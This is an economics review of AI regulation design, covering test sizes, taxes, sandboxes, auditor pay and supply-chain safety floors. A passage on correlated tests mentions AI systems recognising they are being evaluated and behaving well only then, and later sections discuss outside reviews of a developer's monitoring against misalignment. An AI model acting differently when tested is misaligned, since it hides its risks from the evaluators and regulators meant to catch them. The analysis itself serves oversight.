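The developer does not know its own risk, so its type is its belief about that risk. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, with a view anywhere from the regulator's own to certainty that the system will harm nobody. The regulator cannot see which view the developer holds. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the disagreement as honest, and neither side changes its mind just because the other disagrees.

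A larger trial is more likely to produce information. If μ people take part, the probability is

π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α

for trials smaller than κ, and 1 for larger ones. So κ is the smallest trial that is certain to be informative. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that small trials are more informative.

If the regulator expects the system's benefits to exceed its harms, it favours immediate release. Otherwise it expects a net loss from each user, and the only reason to let anyone use the system is to learn about it. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the value of learning with its cost in an information benefit-cost ratio:

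Λ = [β/(1 − β)] × (expected later gain per person) / (expected net loss per trial user).

Here β is the weight on the second period and 1 − β is the weight on the first. The later gain comes from being able to release the system if the news is good and withdraw it if the news is bad. The developer's ratio is higher than the regulator's because the developer ignores most of the harm to others and is more optimistic about the rest.

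In a population of N people, someone with a ratio of Λ prefers a trial of size

μ = κ × min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}.

Suppose α is 0.5 and κ is 10% of the population. The term in the inner brackets is then 5Λ, and the exponent is 2. A regulator with a Λ of 0.1 gets 0.5² = 0.25, so it wants to test on a quarter of κ, or 2.5% of users. A developer with a Λ of 0.2 gets 1² = 1 and wants to test on the full 10%.

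A numerical example shows why the regulator prefers the smaller trial. Suppose the population is one million, and the regulator expects a net loss of $100 from each trial user. It values the information at $10 per person, or $10 million in total, after weighting the two periods. A trial on 2.5% of users costs $2.5 million and has a 50% chance of producing the information, for an expected net gain of $2.5 million. A trial on 10% is certain to produce the information but costs $10 million, for no net gain. A developer that expects a loss of $50 per user would prefer the larger trial.

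A developer that suffers none of the harm would skip the trial and release the system to everyone, as long as people would pay for it. But developers do sometimes restrict a release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which they interpret as a trial to learn about risks before wider release.

### Why taxes fall short

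The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax, which makes whoever causes the harm pay for it. The tax can depend on the harm that actually occurs or on the harm the regulator expects.

A tax on actual harm works perfectly in the model if the developer shares the regulator's beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects to pay less. Suppose release is worth $100 million, no testing is possible, and the regulator thinks there is a 16% chance of a defect that causes $1 billion of harm. The regulator expects $160 million of harm and opposes release. A developer that puts the chance at 4% expects to pay $40 million, so it goes ahead. Unlike the developers with limited assets in the previous section, this one could pay the full tax, but it thinks it is unlikely to owe it.

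If the regulator instead charges $160 million in advance, based on its own estimate, the developer's optimism about harm to others no longer matters. But the developer may also underestimate the harm to itself. Suppose a defect would cost the developer $200 million on top of the damage to others. The regulator estimates this expected loss at $32 million and the developer at $8 million. The efficient tax also includes the $24 million difference, so a more optimistic developer owes more.

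This gives developers a reason to feign pessimism. If release is worth $180 million and the regulator expects $192 million of harm in total, the regulator wants to prevent release, and the full tax of $184 million does so. But if the developer claims to share the regulator's fears, it pays only $160 million, releases the system and expects to gain $12 million. That gain is an information rent that comes from hiding its opinion, since the developer knows nothing about the risk that the regulator doesn't.

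The regulator could avoid asking about beliefs by charging every developer the same tax per user. This works in the second period, when the regulator sets the tax at zero if the evidence favours release and takes all the revenue if it doesn't. Guerreiro and colleagues' Proposition 5 shows that the best single tax generally falls short in the first period, because developers with different beliefs respond to it differently.

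Suppose there are two equally common types of developer and the population is still one million. The regulator still expects a loss of $100 per trial user and values the information at $10 per person. The first type expects a loss of $50 and also values the information at $10. The second is more optimistic, expecting a loss of $20 and valuing the information at $12. The last column uses the regulator's estimates.

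| Rule for the trial | First developer tests on | Second developer tests on | Average net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Tax of $50 per user | 2.5% | 7.3% | 1.86 |
| Tax of $86 per user | 1.4% | 3.2% | 2.39 |
| Tax of $100 per user | 1.1% | 2.5% | 2.36 |
| Limit of 2.5% of users | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.50 |

The best tax is about $86, and it achieves more than 95% of what a limit on the size of the trial would. The limit's bigger advantage is that the regulator can set it without knowing what developers believe or how common each belief is. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax could match the limit exactly by confiscating the revenue from any trial of the wrong size, but such a tax is effectively a limit.

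### Test first, then approve

Proposition 6 gives the best policy in the model, which has two stages. If the regulator expects immediate release to benefit society, it allows the release. If not, it caps the trial at the regulator's preferred size, then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must withdraw it. Every developer wants a trial at least that large, so they all test up to the cap. This policy achieves the social optimum even though the regulator never learns what any developer believes.

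The policy works because the regulator's preferred trial doesn't depend on the developer's belief. In the earlier examples, the regulator wanted one round of testing from the safe developer and three from the risky one, so it needed to know which was which. Here it can choose the trial's size from its own estimates, and the later decision depends on results that both sides see. Guerreiro and colleagues say that testing in their model is meant to produce information that neither side had, and does not screen developers by type.

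The rule also caps the size of the trial, so it is not a minimum testing requirement. A minimum of 2.5% would change nothing in the example, because both developers would still test on 10%. Requiring a trial on exactly 5% would expose too many people, reducing the net gain from $2.5 million to $2.07 million. The policy's one minimum is that a system the regulator considers too risky must go through some trial before full release, but nothing in the model justifies making the trial larger than the efficient size.

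This depends on the trial being a small release that can itself do harm. Developers can also red-team a system by hiring experts to attack it and find its weaknesses. The 2025 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles) used "beta testing" for both methods, while the 2026 version concentrates on limited releases. Red-teaming in a secure laboratory exposes far fewer people, and the developer has to pay for it. A developer will therefore tend to do too little of it, and a cap would not help. The earlier arguments about minimum requirements still apply to such tests.

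The model also leaves out any fixed cost of running a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with such a cost, some systems would be neither tested nor released, and the developer and the regulator would disagree about which ones.

The policy is optimal only by the regulator's own estimates. If the first developer is right that each trial user causes a loss of $50, a trial on 2.5% of users is worth $3.75 million and one on 10% is worth $5 million, so the limit costs society $1.25 million. If the regulator is right, the limit saves $2.5 million. A regulator choosing between these two trials should therefore impose the limit if it thinks its own estimate has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct.

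Finally, a trial is useful only if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. If release is irreversible, the regulator's best policy is to approve the systems it expects to be beneficial and forbid the rest. This might apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because it cannot recall the copies.

### What if the developer chooses what to build?

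The first version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), instead found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough to achieve the social optimum. In that version, the developer also decides how novel its system will be, and the harm from more novel systems is more uncertain. Approval keeps the worst systems off the market, but the developer still has little reason to care about the harm done by systems that pass.

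In an example with invented numbers, a familiar design is worth $40 million and harms nobody. A novel design is worth $100 million but is equally likely to do $90 million or $200 million of harm. A trial reveals which, and the regulator approves the novel design only if the harm is $90 million. Society's expected gain from the novel design is therefore half of $10 million, or $5 million, while the developer's is half of $100 million, or $50 million. Because the developer would earn less from the familiar design, it builds the novel one. Society's expected gain is then $35 million lower than it would have been with the familiar design, even though the regulator makes the right decision about every system it sees.

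Making the developer pay for the harm would solve this problem if the developer knew the risk, because the novel design would then be worth only $5 million to it. In the 2023 model, full liability achieves the social optimum, and mandatory testing combined with liability up to the developer's revenue comes close. But in that model the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs. A developer convinced that the novel design was harmless would expect to keep the full $100 million even under full liability, and would build it.

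By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had added disagreement to the model, dropped the choice of novelty and adopted the two-stage policy. Their current result is therefore about systems that already exist, and doesn't show that testing and approval will lead developers to build the right ones.

### When the developer learns more than the regulator

Public test results are another strong assumption. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a firm that learns more than its regulator as it develops a technology. Both start with the same beliefs, but the regulator doesn't know how or how quickly the firm will learn. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, its development is irreversible, and the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that leaves the regulator best off in the worst case.

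One paper finds that the regulator should let the firm develop the technology up to a limit, with no extra tax on each step. The regulator moves the limit as its own information changes. The paper calls this rule an adaptive sandbox.

A simple example shows why a limit is useful. Suppose one more step of development brings a gain of 10 if the technology is beneficial. If it is harmful, society loses 90, but the firm loses only 30. Society wants the step if the technology is more than 90% likely to be beneficial, while the firm wants it if the likelihood is above 75%.

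| Firm's private estimate that the technology is beneficial | Firm wants to continue | Society would want to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | No |
| 85% | Yes | No |
| 95% | Yes | Yes |

When the firm stops voluntarily, society would also want it to stop. Below the limit, the regulator can therefore rely on the firm to act on bad news, and a tax on each step might interfere with that. The regulator has less reason to trust the firm's reports of good news. A firm that is 85% confident will claim to be 95% confident, so the regulator cannot know whether to relax the limit.

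Koh and Sanguanmoo call the middle case weak optimism. It is most likely when disasters are rare but severe, because every month without one makes the firm a little more confident. Without a firm limit, this kind of learning can cause arbitrarily large losses for the regulator and can be worse than no learning.

Asking the firm to report what it has learned does not improve the guarantee. This weakens the case for screening, but only in the worst case. A regulator that knew how firms learn might do better on average with another rule, such as a tax that varied with the level of development. But the best tax would depend heavily on the details of that learning.

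Unlike a minimum requirement, the adaptive sandbox also gives the regulator no reason to change the rule after seeing what a firm does. In the earlier example, a regulator that saw a developer do 5 units of testing was tempted to order 2 more. Under the sandbox, a firm that stops below the limit reveals that the regulator would want it to stop too. Among the rules with the best guarantee against uncertainty about both the firm's learning and its preferences, the adaptive sandbox is the only one that a regulator would always want to keep.

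An earlier version of the paper, from September 2024, deals more directly with rents because its regulator also values the revenue it collects. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the limit with a fixed fee equal to the most that a firm expecting to learn nothing would pay to take part. If such a firm would gain $40 million by developing the technology up to the limit, the fee is $40 million. A firm whose private learning is worth another $10 million keeps that $10 million as a rent.

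Here the fee reduces the rent and the limit controls the risk, but the two are connected because a regulator that collects the firm's gain has a reason to permit more development. The best limit lies between what the regulator would choose if it considered only the public and what the firm would choose on its own. Trying to capture the rent therefore makes this regulator less cautious, whereas under the claim about uniform minimums it would demand more testing.

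In a more recent model, firms learn by waiting as well as by expanding. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, find that the best guarantee then comes from an adaptive cap on how fast the technology may grow. Such a cap is also a kind of uniform minimum, since it sets a minimum time for reaching a given size. If a developer may add at most one million users a month, for example, reaching ten million takes at least ten months. But the delay is meant to allow time for learning.

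Evidence on how such rules work in practice is limited. Regulators have used sandboxes for financial technology since 2015, but *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds little evidence on whether they are good policy, beyond some indication that they benefit participating firms. Those sandboxes also typically relax existing rules and offer guidance, so they provide only weak evidence about a policy that makes trials compulsory and lets the regulator block release.

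### When is reducing rents the wrong aim?

The regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model has no reason to reduce rents, partly because the model counts the developer's gains equally with everyone else's and assumes that raising public money has no extra cost. The developer charges as much as its customers will pay, but the regulator doesn't mind because the price only moves money from the customers to the developer. If public money were costly to raise, or if the regulator valued developers' profits less than everyone else's gains, it would want to collect some of that money. Even then, a fixed fee would do so without changing the size of the trial, as long as the developer still took part.

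The other reason is that the developer has no useful secret. If the developer's private belief is only an opinion and the regulator trusts its own estimate, learning that belief would not change the regulator's decision. Paying to discover it, or adding tests to reduce the developer's profit from it, would waste money. A regulator that treated developers' opinions as evidence would have some reason to want honest reports, but the model assumes that neither side learns from the other's view.

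Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well if developers have much better information than the regulator, the two sides broadly agree about the risks, and the courts can enforce payment. When developers do know more, information rents also matter again, because a developer that knows its system is dangerous can gain by hiding the danger.

A developer might know no more about its own risk than the regulator does when it begins testing, but it gains private information as soon as it sees the results. If it can keep those results to itself, a testing requirement could create the information advantage that the regulator wanted to remove. A regulator that requires tests therefore also needs to see the results.

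## How accurate must the tests be?

Seeing test results helps a regulator only if dangerous systems usually fail. In the earlier examples, testing uncovered defects that the developer then repaired. Suppose instead that a test gives only a pass or a fail, and the regulator permits release after a pass. A risky developer is now one that knows its system is too dangerous to release and cannot fix it. It may still apply, because a dangerous system sometimes passes.

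The gamble is worth taking if

α · R > C,

where α is the false-pass rate (the chance that a dangerous system passes), R is the profit from release and C is the cost of the test. With a profit of $500 million, a false-pass rate of 5% and a $10 million test, the risky developer expects to earn $25 million from release, or $15 million after paying for the test. That $15 million is an information rent, because a regulator that knew the developer's type would refuse permission and the developer would earn nothing.

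*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to companies that know whether their drugs work. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average and applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the trial is just as accurate as before.

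### Adding a second test

Suppose the AI regulator adds a second $10 million test whose errors are independent of the first test's. The risky developer then has a 0.25% chance of passing both, which is worth $1.25 million. It would pay for the second test only after passing the first, so it expects to spend $10.5 million on testing. It stays out and earns no rent.

This supports the claim about uniform minimums because a higher requirement removes a rent and separates the two types of developer. It also works when both developers pay the same for each test, which is not true of exit caused by testing costs alone.

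But a safe developer that passes each test 95% of the time passes both only 90% of the time, so its expected profit falls by $33 million, from $465 million to about $432 million. Suppose that a risky system would do $1 billion of damage, that customers gain nothing beyond what they pay, and that the two types of developer are equally common. Under a single test, each risky applicant costs society $35 million on average: $10 million for the test, plus a 5% chance of a net loss of $500 million. For each pair of one safe and one risky developer, the second test therefore saves $35 million and costs $33 million. If safe developers outnumbered risky ones by more than about 5%, the second test would do more harm than good.

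An application fee could deter the gamble more cheaply. With a $16 million fee and a single $10 million test, the risky developer would pay $26 million for an expected $25 million. The safe developer would still pass 95% of the time, and its fee would go to the public instead of using up engineers and computers. However, the fee would also shut out any safe developer whose system would earn less than about $27 million, although risky developers of that size would have no reason to gamble even without the fee.

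A public testing facility would help small developers with their fixed costs, but if it charged nothing, every risky developer would have a reason to apply. Subsidies make more sense if applicants are unsure about their own products. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) models that situation, with the regulator paying part of the cost of the experiments.

The regulator must also limit retries. If the risky developer could retake the single test without limit, with new errors each time, it would need 20 attempts on average to pass, spending $200 million and keeping $300 million. Under the two-test rule, each attempt loses money, so retries don't help.

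### When tests make the same mistake

Two tests of an AI system may use similar questions or miss the same problems. The system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well both times. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists such awareness among the limitations of its assessment and notes that it may be more common than the company believes.

If ρ is the correlation between the two results, the risky developer's chance of passing both tests is

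α² + ρα(1 − α).

The table applies the same correlation to both developers.

| Correlation | Risky developer passes both | Risky developer's expected gain ($ million) | Safe developer passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | −9.25 | 90.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | −4.5 | 91.2% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 0.25 | 92.2% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 5 | 93.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 14.5 | 95% |

The gamble becomes profitable again at a correlation of about 0.4. If the correlation is 1, the second test only repeats the first and adds to the cost.

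Adding more tests may not solve the problem. Suppose that 2.5% of risky systems would pass every test, and that the rest of the 5% false-pass rate is due to chance. The risky developer's chance of passing would then never fall below 2.5%, a chance worth $12.5 million, however many tests the regulator added. Ten tests would make the gamble unprofitable, but most of them would deter the developer only through their cost. A safe developer whose failures are independent across tests would have only a 60% chance of passing all ten. A regulator that wants to raise the minimum should therefore look for a different kind of test before requiring more tests of the same kind.

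### A standard for the most profitable system

Bates and colleagues also estimate what a company could expect to gain by seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for a drug it knows is ineffective. They simplify the agency's rules into three standards and assume the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Standard | Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $1 billion ($ million) | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
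|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two independent trials | 0.0625% | −49 | −44 | 13 |
| Success in one trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | 450 |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −1 | 444 | 4,900 |

The two-trial standard deters companies from gambling on ineffective drugs of typical value, but not on the most lucrative ones. It also depends on the two trials being independent. If they always agreed, an ineffective drug would pass 2.5% of the time, and a company that stood to earn $10 billion if it passed would gain $200 million on average instead of losing $44 million.

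A uniform standard for AI would have the same weakness. To deter every risky developer, the regulator would have to set it for the most valuable system, making it stricter than necessary for all the others.

These calculations leave out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and penalties for knowingly testing a bad product, all of which discourage companies from gambling on a test. They also assume that companies know whether their products work. Bates and colleagues point out that companies seldom do. A standard that deters companies from testing products they know are bad may not deter companies that are too optimistic about their products.

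Bates and colleagues' solution is a menu of licences, like the one in Singh and colleagues' AI model. The menu includes every licence under which an applicant with a bad product cannot expect to earn back the cost of the trial, C. An applicant that could earn R does best with an all-or-nothing licence whose false-pass rate is C/R. If the test costs $10 million, this rate is 2% for a system worth $500 million and 20% for one worth $50 million, and the regulator doesn't need to know either value.

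The looser standard can make effective products much more likely to pass. In one of Bates and colleagues' examples, the trial result is normally distributed, and an effective product raises the average result by one standard deviation. Such a product passes about 26% of the time when the false-pass rate is 5%, and about 56% of the time when it is 20%.

They prove that if the regulator knows nothing about how common bad products are, a menu gives it the best worst-case result only if no bad applicant can expect a profit. Otherwise, when nearly all potential applicants have bad products, those that apply in the hope of passing do more harm than the good ones can offset. Bates and colleagues extend the rule to multi-stage trials, so that an applicant cannot profit from a bad product by choosing when to stop.

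### Which requirements can a regulator enforce?

Singh and colleagues prove that licences can admit every compliant AI provider and exclude all the others only if the set of non-compliant systems is convex and closed. Convex means, roughly, that mixing non-compliant systems cannot produce a compliant one, and closed means that the set includes its own boundary. A closed, convex set of probability distributions is called a credal set.

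Suppose a regulator requires a system to answer more than 70% of questions correctly in each of two languages. One model scores 90% in English and 60% in Hindi, and another scores 60% in English and 90% in Hindi. Both fail, but a provider that sends each question to one of them at random scores 75% in both languages and passes without improving either model.

No set of licences can handle this case correctly. Under any licence, the provider's expected earnings from the mixture are the average of its expected earnings from the two models. So if the provider can't expect to earn back the entry fee with either model, it can't with the mixture. The regulator must therefore either exclude a provider that meets the requirement or admit at least one that doesn't.

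Many safety rules require a developer to pass every item on a checklist. Singh and colleagues note that even if a regulator could enforce each item separately, it might not be able to enforce them all together. The regulator could exclude any result that a mixture of failing systems could produce, but this would also exclude some compliant providers. Or it could set a threshold for the average score, which mixing models cannot raise above the better model's average. But a provider could then make up for a poor score in one language with a high score in another.

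When the requirement meets the condition, a licence can work like a series of bets. In an invented example, a system must behave safely in more than 90% of test cases, and the provider pays a $10 million entry fee for a licence that starts at the same value. The licence's value grows by one eighteenth after each safe response and halves after each unsafe one. If the system behaves safely exactly 90% of the time, the average change is zero, so the provider cannot expect to earn more than the fee. After 200 cases, the licence would be worth about $283 million if 95% of responses were safe, but about $160,000 if 90% were. Providers can choose larger or smaller bets, which makes this a menu, and the licence's value has an upper limit.

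Singh and colleagues simulated a regulator that prohibited three patterns of results but tested for each one separately. A provider that mixed the three patterns equally obtained a licence. When the regulator tested against every possible mixture, the provider did not seek a licence.

Another experiment used pictures of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. The fee was 15 and the maximum licence was 250. A model trained to avoid this shortcut reached the maximum, while an ordinary model never earned back its fee.

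The last experiment limited the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to 0.6. The test statistic tended to overstate the gap, so providers with a gap of 0.5 might not take part even though they met the limit. Those with a gap of 0.45 or less took part.

These results show that the licences can work when the regulator sees a fair sample of a system's behaviour. But none of the experiments involved a frontier model or a provider with real money at stake. Singh and colleagues warn that developers may tailor dangerous systems to pass narrow tests, and that entry fees could favour large incumbents. Their guarantees also assume that providers maximise expected profit. A strict test can also drive out compliant providers. In another of their examples, the fee is 15% of the market's value, and at the strictest settings compliant providers pass less than 15% of the time, so nobody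 applies.

### Who pays the tester?

The false-pass rate depends not only on the test but also on who carries it out. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence of this, from a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat already had a uniform testing requirement. Factories with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year, based on three visits, and the regulator could close factories that didn't. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories in the control group reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they hadn't taken. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports,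 and the rules limited how many factories an audit team could take on, but the reports were still unreliable.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 factories in the experiment to a new system. Under this system, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

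In the control group, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance with a pollution limit. The new system cut this share by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining can't fully explain the improvement. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories.

These results also give a rough false-pass rate. In the control group, the independent engineers found that 44% of readings broke the limit. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they passed about 65% of the violations. The same calculation gives about 14% under the new system.

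At a false-pass rate of either 14% or 65%, the AI developer with $500 million at stake would find it worth gambling $10 million on a single test. Requiring two independent tests with a 14% false-pass rate would deter the developer, because only 2% of dangerous systems would pass both. At 65%, 42% would pass both. Changing how testers are paid could therefore matter more than doubling the amount of testing.

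Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to measure than the risk of an AI system, and an engineer can check a reading a few days later with the same equipment.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) nevertheless draw similar conclusions for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They call for rules that stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

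### What can an outsider learn about an AI developer?

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) shows how hard it is to check a developer's account of its own risk. The review, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour.

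Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. In the economic model's terms, the developer passed the test, but the test's false-pass rate is unknown.

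Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would have concluded from the published report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a developer with worse results might have used that right.

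METR later obtained much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Part of the problem was that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it.

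The same access did produce one significant disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a regulator had tied extra testing to that threshold, the developer and the outside reviewer might have disagreed about whether the testing was required.

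Staffing also limits what outsiders can check. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who welcomes the arrangement but argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

Even a well-staffed regulator would struggle to show that a test is accurate enough. A single $10 million test deters the developer with $500 million at stake only if its false-pass rate is below 2%. To establish that with 95% confidence, the regulator would have to run the test on about 150 known dangerous systems and see every one fail. The regulator is unlikely to have that many comparable frontier models, and a test that catches planted flaws may still miss the ones a developer is hiding.

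## How do competition and the supply chain change the effect of a minimum?

In the examples so far, one developer has built and tested the whole product. In practice, a company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes will probably adapt another company's general model, such as GPT or Claude. Both companies can work on safety, and each would prefer the other to do more.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model this supply chain in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). In their model, the regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. A general developer then invests in safety, and a specialist adds to it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

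In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the general developer earns

½s₁ − s₀²

and the specialist earns

½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²,

where s₀ is the safety of the general model and s₁ is that of the finished product. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5.

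### A floor for the specialist alone

Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the companies already achieve. The general developer can now stop investing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself or give up the product. The specialist still gains by meeting the minimum, since it spends 0.240 to earn 0.245, but the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

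A lower floor can reduce safety more. With these numbers, the general developer gains by stopping whenever the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, and the specialist then does only the minimum. A floor of 0.38 therefore reduces safety by almost a quarter.

| Floor for general model | Floor for finished product | Safety of finished product | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
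| None | None | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without the minimum, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so a general developer that invests less ends up with a less valuable product. The minimum removes this reason to invest. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the minimum to a rule that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who can then relax their own checks.

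Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires in a wide range of cases where the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, even if the companies can renegotiate how they share revenue. But a minimum above the safety level they would reach without regulation cannot backfire in this way, so the result is not an objection to a demanding minimum for a single product.

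This problem is worse when one minimum covers many products, because the same level may be high for some and low for others. In an example from the paper's first version, three specialists in different fields face the same minimum. Two of their products become less safe, and total safety across the three falls.

### The same floor at every stage

A minimum could be uniform across the supply chain in two ways, with very different effects. If both companies must meet the same safety level, only the general developer has to act, because the specialist inherits a model that already complies. With a minimum of 0.5, the general developer doubles its investment while the specialist still adds 0.25. The product becomes safer, but the general developer's profit falls by a third. If the minimum were above about 0.68, the general developer would lose money and leave, and there would be no product.

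Requiring the same amount of work from each company works better. If each must add 0.5, the product's safety doubles to 1, and both companies earn more than they would without regulation.

The two companies could not reach this outcome through a simple promise. Once the general developer has added 0.5, the specialist earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise but can earn 0.313 by breaking it and adding 0.25. The general developer expects this and invests less. Both companies therefore have a reason to want regulation, which makes the promise binding.

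None of these gains is an information rent, because in the model the companies know each other's costs and have no private information to hide from the regulator. Under the floor of 0.49, the general developer would gain just as much if the regulator knew everything. The model therefore cannot show whether a minimum reduces information rents, but it does show how a minimum changes the profit from release. For example, if a floor of 0.49 applied only to the finished product, almost any extra cost would drive the specialist out.

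Private information would probably make a rule for specialists alone look worse. In the model, the specialist sees exactly how safe the general model is. In reality, a specialist cannot easily find weaknesses it has inherited, as Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East, so the duty to test would fall on the company that knows less.

### When specialists fill the gap anyway

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a general developer that supplies several competing firms and finds that a minimum does not backfire. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and both they and the developer can reduce that cost by collecting more data for safety training. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

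The firms' response to the general developer seems crucial. In Tsoy's model, each firm has a target and makes up whatever the developer does not provide. If the target is 100 units of safety training and the developer provides the equivalent of 60, each firm adds 40. If the developer provided only 50, each firm would add 50, even without regulation. A floor of 90 for finished products therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to leave the work to the firms.

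A floor for the general developer can be equally ineffective. If the developer has to provide 80 units instead of 60, each firm cuts its own contribution from 40 to 20, and the total remains 100. Safety improves only if the developer's floor is above the firms' target of 100.

Competition here leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. But with more competitors, each firm has less business to protect and lowers its safety target. Strict minimums reduce profits further, and Tsoy warns that firms may then stop using the model or its developer may leave the market.

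Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic answers or bad advice, not catastrophes, and assumes perfect enforcement. No company in the model has private information about its risk, which is also true of the model by Laufer and colleagues.

### Why more competitors can mean less information

Firms do have such information in the model in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024), where a regulator must decide whether to permit a new technology. The firms know how good everyone's products would be, while the regulator knows only the range of possibilities. The firms can make recommendations but cannot prove anything, and the regulator can neither pay them nor commit in advance. The firm with the best product takes the whole market.

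One firm, the incumbent, already earns a profit from the old technology. It recommends the new one only if it would win the new market and earn more there, so its recommendation is reliable. The other firms earn nothing now, so they recommend the new technology whenever they would win, even if it is harmful. A cautious regulator that forbids the technology by default will listen only to the incumbent.

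To illustrate the drawback, suppose the old product has a quality of 50, and each firm's new product is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product beats the old one | Chance that the incumbent recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

With ten firms, the new technology is almost certain to be an improvement, but the regulator gets trustworthy confirmation of this only a tenth of the time. A less cautious regulator would permit the technology by default once there were enough competitors. It would then make the opposite mistake and sometimes approve a harmful product.

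Callander and Li see the same pattern in the history of FM radio in the US. In the 1930s, the incumbent broadcaster RCA told the regulator that FM would interfere with AM stations and early television. The regulator restricted FM, delaying its spread by more than a decade.

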